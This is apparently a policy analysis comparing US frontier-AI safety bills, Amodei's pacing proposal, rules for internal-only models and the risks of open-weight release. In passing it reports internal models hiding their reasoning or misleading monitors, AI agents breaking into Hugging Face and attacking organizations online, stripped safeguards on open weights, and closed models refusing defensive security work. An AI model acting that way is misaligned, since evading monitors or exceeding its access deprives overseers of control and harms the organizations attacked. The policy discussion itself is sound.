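Several plans for testing were circulating by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three bills, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also describes the July version of one of them, FRONTIER. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out Amodei's plan.

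| Proposal | Status | Who tests or audits | When | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | voluntary, signed in September | company teams and outside auditors | auditors due by 31 December | none that binds |
| FRONTIER Act | introduced in July, revised in November | licensed private verifiers | continuously, at the largest developers | emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
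| MONITOR Act | introduced on 3 December | private verifiers | before release | no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies | before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Amodei's plan | essay of 30 November | government agencies or licensed outsiders | from the start of training or internal use | regulators can block training, internal use or release |

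The accord is the weakest of these but the quickest to take effect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The companies have about three months after signing to hire auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

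Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Its weakness is that although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about ten numbered releases in that time.

MONITOR comes closest to the kind of rule critics have in mind, since no covered model could come out until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. How much it slowed releases would depend on how fast the verifiers worked.

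FRONTIER wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. In the July version, each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development or use. A 45-day emergency order would last about as long as the median lead at the top of the index, so even a short order could take up a model's whole time in first place.

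The bill originally barred states from adding similar duties. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under her proposal, developers could face several definitions of a modified model at once.

### A 60- to 90-day wait and a seven-week lead

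Amodei's most unusual proposal mainly concerns how companies use their own models, rather than when they release them. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement, and to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

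Such a wait is longer than most models stay in first place. Of the 15 leads on Epoch AI's index that had clearly ended, 11 lasted less than 60 days and 13 less than 90. So in most cases, a better model would already be public by the time the company could use its own for research.

Anthropic's version of the wait starts when training ends, but a lead starts at public release. A company that tested a model for six weeks after training would have only 18 days of a 60-day wait left at release. The wait also wouldn't stop the company from selling the model or using older ones in research.

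The time a company would lose by waiting 75 days to use a new model depends on how much the model would have sped up its research. If the model made research 25% faster, the company could have done the same work in 60 days, so it would lose 15 days. If the model doubled the speed, the company would lose 37.5 days. The rule would therefore delay research most when AI speeds up AI research most, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

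A company that waited alone would fall 15 days behind with each such model. With three a year, it would lose 45 days, almost the length of a median lead. If the law bound every competitor, each would lose about the same time, so their order would hardly change, but the whole frontier would move more slowly. The same is true of testing before release. If one company held back a model for four weeks and its rivals didn't, a seven-week lead would shrink to three.

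The pace of releases may be part of the reason Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as noting that this is far shorter than the proposed legal wait. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

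Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, before presenting it as a safety measure. That is some evidence the delay is real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

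A law that binds all American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait lasted 15 days and Chinese developers kept their own pace, a dozen waits would use up six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, considers the plan far too small because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe needs many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

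The proposal also requires someone to define "much more capable." Amodei gives no figures for the capability thresholds he would use to pace development and leaves them to an agency. A company could try to avoid the wait by advancing in several modest steps, as with the hypothetical 5-point test. Officials would also need to know how much AI already contributes to AI research, which a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to track.

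### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers who work inside a company while it trains a model can examine early versions and follow the training, then spend the last weeks on what changed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company. They would assess training processes as well as finished models and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

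In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups, each with a set scope. Placing six evaluators at each of about five frontier labs would take about 30 people, and that number wouldn't have to grow with the number of releases.

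Both arrangements are voluntary, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders who work in a company's offices for years may also come to see things as its staff do. Bank supervision, which Amodei uses as a model, has the same weakness.

Duties can also apply to the developer, so that they continue however many models it releases. FRONTIER's annual audits and permanent verifiers work this way. A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal goes further and would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Individual high-risk systems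 would still need approval before release.

An auditor can find that a company follows its safety framework perfectly even if the framework misses what a new model can do. Companies may also write a framework mainly to satisfy the law. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy. Continuous duties would catch more if each release were also tested for dangerous skills, and that test could be short because the evaluators would already know the model's predecessors.

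### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover a model that is never released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarized the Axios report as saying that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop.

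These accounts come from unnamed employees, so outsiders can't judge how common the behaviour is. But unreleased models do important work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It therefore apparently wouldn't have covered the breach that prompted it.

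The other proposals differ on when their rules apply. MONITOR's approval rule applies at release. FRONTIER ties its public reports to deployment, which it defines as making a model available to third parties, but its frameworks, risk reports and emergency orders also cover internal use. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using one internally or releases one.

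Requiring strict approval for release without any rules on internal use could make things worse. A company facing a long approval process might keep its best model in-house, where it could still write code and run experiments for the next one, as Claude already does at Anthropic. The public would see fewer new models, while the company's best model worked, without outside checks, on the research that Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow.

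## Rules for models that anyone can download

When a regulator finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model that is already on sale, the developer can fix the model, block some users or switch it off. A developer that has published its weights can't do any of this to the copies on other people's computers, so a rule for open-weight models can take full effect only if it applies by the time the weights are published.

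### What developers lose by publishing

Closed developers can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. They can also improve these defences as people find ways around them. All of this depends on controlling access to the model, so developers lose it permanently when they publish, as AISI explains. Others can also remove the refusals trained into the weights, and thousands of altered copies without safeguards are already public, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

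Misuse is also harder to detect when people can download a model. A company that runs a model as a service can notice a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents and tell the police, but it has no record of what people do with a model on their own machines. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that nobody can rely any longer on detecting a weapons project through the model it uses. Investigators would have to look for other traces, such as purchases of materials.

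The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and "dual-use" biology tasks, meaning research that could help make either medicines or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that defeat the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can fix those weaknesses for every customer.

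The same permanence is useful to honest users. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and no company can later change or withdraw the model. AISI's safety researchers also need access to weights for some of their work.

### The months between closed and open models

Defenders usually get some warning, because closed models have tended to reach a new level of ability several months before open ones. A government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed model can therefore expect it in an open model soon. AISI calls the interval between the two a preparation time, and estimates from its tests that it is four to seven months for hacking. During that time, software companies can use the closed model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would later look for with the open one.

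In 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, and disclosures of software flaws then spiked, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 30 days to harden their systems and created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

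The plan works only if dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, people outside the company learn about them, open models take months to catch up, and defenders finish in time. Each of these conditions is only partly true.

Open models can lead closed ones in a single skill. At its launch in August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws. Axios reported that this beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though GLM-5.3 trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Overall scores alone would not have revealed its lead in finding flaws.

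Open models can also catch up suddenly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and the jump in hacking ability came from training the same base model further. A new training method might produce a similar jump in models that people have already downloaded, in which case there would be no advance warning from a closed model.

The amount of warning depends most on when outsiders learn what a closed model can do. Evaluators disagree about whether GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos, but if it did, the warning before Z.ai published the weights in late August looks like this:

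| Who knew about the ability | From | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | about six months |
| Selected defenders | April | four to five months |
| Everyone, through the public release of Fable 5 | 9 June | eleven weeks |
| Everyone, if Anthropic had kept the model internal and said nothing | late August | none |

In the last case, the open model itself would have been the first public sign of the ability. Published estimates of the open-closed lag leave out such models, so they can't show how likely this is. Secrecy would probably slow open developers too, since they couldn't train on the secret model's answers and might not know that the ability was possible, but nobody has measured by how much.

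A company that keeps a model internal can still give most of the warning a release would by telling the right people what the model can do. Trump's order invites developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but a company that never plans a release has no date to count back from. The White House also doesn't plan to publish the details of its review. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start. The government's head start does little to help a water company that doesn't know what to prepare for.

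Whether defenders can finish in time depends on the danger. A browser maker can fix a flaw in days, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an open model can turn the published fix into an attack before users receive the update. Preparing for engineered diseases takes much longer, because it involves vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks.

### Adapting to the spread or restricting it

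Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that governments should use it to make society harder to attack and give up trying to stop the spread permanently. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called adaptation a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

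Toner's reason is that reaching a known capability gets cheaper over time. A policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover everyone who can afford a model with that ability, and their number grows every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

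Nuclear controls didn't face that problem. They were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that they still required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner criticizes a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding technical safeguards. She accepts most of their argument that AI may make mass attacks much easier, that some people will try them, that governments can't reliably prevent them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions of people.

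Those premises support restricting release more strongly than she allows, because officials can end a delay but can't recall a published model. Suppose they can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If they delay its release for three months and it turns out to be harmless, its users have lost three months of access, but if the developer publishes it and it turns out to be dangerous, no later decision can fix the mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he wants safety tests for all powerful models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

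The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer, and says that many people who argue for nonproliferation actually want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides still disagree about permanent control, which would require more and more surveillance as dangerous models get closer to running on a home computer.

Toner doesn't promise that adapting will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. Her argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

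*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which how openly a developer may release each model depends on a risk assessment. Developers already do something similar when they offer a model through an API before publishing its weights. The gap was 11 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, two weeks for GLM-5.3 and 23 days for Mistral Large 4. These gaps are all too short for a four-week test, but extending them to four weeks would cost the developers little, since they can sell access in the meantime.

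### How current rules treat open models

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the models. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro's licence should therefore qualify, but those of Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 probably don't. A model also loses the exemption if it counts as a systemic risk, either because it passes the compute threshold or because the Commission designates it as one. Its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed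 model with systemic risk.

Some of those duties make little sense once a model's weights are public. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but Mistral can't recall copies from other people's computers. The Commission could at most get the model removed from cooperating companies' services.

The White House's voluntary review for hacking risks reportedly exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes a slightly different text, in which nothing should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. That wording might still allow a review before release, but the document isn't public, so outsiders can't determine whether it does.

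The government tests open models, but usually too late to affect their release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the weights.

Chinese and foreign developers must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets strict content rules before offering it to the public in China, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 therefore appears to have been the company's own choice. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said it was the first time, to his knowledge,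 that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

### When one country restricts and others publish

The preparation period ends when the first developer anywhere publishes a model with the dangerous ability:

$$\text{warning} = \min_i(\text{date developer } i \text{ publishes}) - \text{date defenders learn of the ability}$$

If American developers would publish such a model after nine months and Chinese developers after six, the warning is six months with or without an American ban. A ban lengthens the warning only if the country's own developers would have published first. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so an American ban usually wouldn't lengthen it. Most governments, universities and startups can't train their own models, and an article in Just Security argues that closing American open-weight development would push them towards Chinese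 ones.

A ban on using Chinese models might protect American companies from hidden flaws in those models, but it would do nothing against an attacker abroad who uses one. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce against companies that have already downloaded the weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. After Kimi K3 came out, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from dealing with the makers of Chinese open models. The Decoder reported that they backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley. A letter against restrictions had the backing of 179 AI companies, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later.

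#### Controls on hosting and chips

Hosting rules are easier to enforce because the largest open models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. Holding them in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people who want to run the model have to rent computing from a company that a government can regulate.

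In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control before anyone sells it in the United States. Officials could take a model off the market if later tests found a problem.

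Either rule would reach ordinary customers more easily than attackers, who could rent bare chips and load any weights onto them. Cloud companies could prevent this by inspecting what their customers run, but that would remove much of the privacy that makes renting attractive. Hosting rules also stop working once models small enough to run at home gain the same abilities. The largest open models trail the frontier by about four months, and models that fit on a home graphics card trail it by about ten. So even perfect worldwide hosting rules would control a given ability for only about six months after it first appeared in an open model.

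Chip export controls act earlier, by making strong models harder to train. Toner thinks they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement but can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters. If Chinese developers took longer to catch up as a result, the preparation period would be longer.

Some chips still get past the controls, though. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with smuggling. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. The real number would be lower because the price of a server also covers other parts, but even 50,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about two weeks.

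#### An international agreement

An agreement between countries to test models before publishing their weights would avoid the problem of one country acting alone, and it would need few members at first. All eight developers known to have released open models with more than 650 billion parameters are in China, the United States or France. As training gets cheaper, more countries would have to join, so the agreement would work better for the newest abilities than for older ones.

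China and the United States have some reason to cooperate, since neither would gain from a terrorist group having a biological weapon. Members of a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have written essays on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests a neutral technical agency whose test results all governments would accept. Chinese developers are already used to submitting models for approval, which could make this easier. But each government would have to trust tests of its own companies' unreleased models, and both see those companies as part of a race.

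### Evidence of harm and of defence

So far, surveys haven't found the increase in cyberattacks that critics of open models fear. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase between the two surveys.

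This is fairly weak evidence of safety. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October poll in the same series, which questioned 2,015 adults chosen to represent the whole population. If the June and September polls were about that size, and 10% of people had reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to reach about 12% for the increase to be statistically detectable. That increase would be roughly five million adults. The September poll also came at most a few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and a survey of individuals can miss attacks on companies and governments.

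Individual cases of misuse aren't clearly tied to open weights either. The security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but open-source agent software can also run on closed models. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks, and Semafor reports that they mostly used closed models. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported that its models had also got onto the open internet and attacked three organizations. Neither company noticed until days or weeks afterwards, so a provider's ability to see misuse is less useful than it sounds.

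The best-documented benefit is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in after a closed American model had refused. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

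Delangue's argument is strongest for organizations like his own, whose skilled engineers can fix a system once for everyone who uses it. Papadatos's is stronger for the many organizations that run old software and install updates late, such as hospitals and local utilities, since a free model helps them little if they have nobody to run it.

Hugging Face's experience is also a weaker argument for publishing weights than it first appears. GLM-5.2 helped because it doesn't refuse requests, but it wouldn't refuse the attackers' requests either. Developers of closed models could have met the same need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their most capable hacking models. But registration takes time, and a company may not have completed it before an attack.
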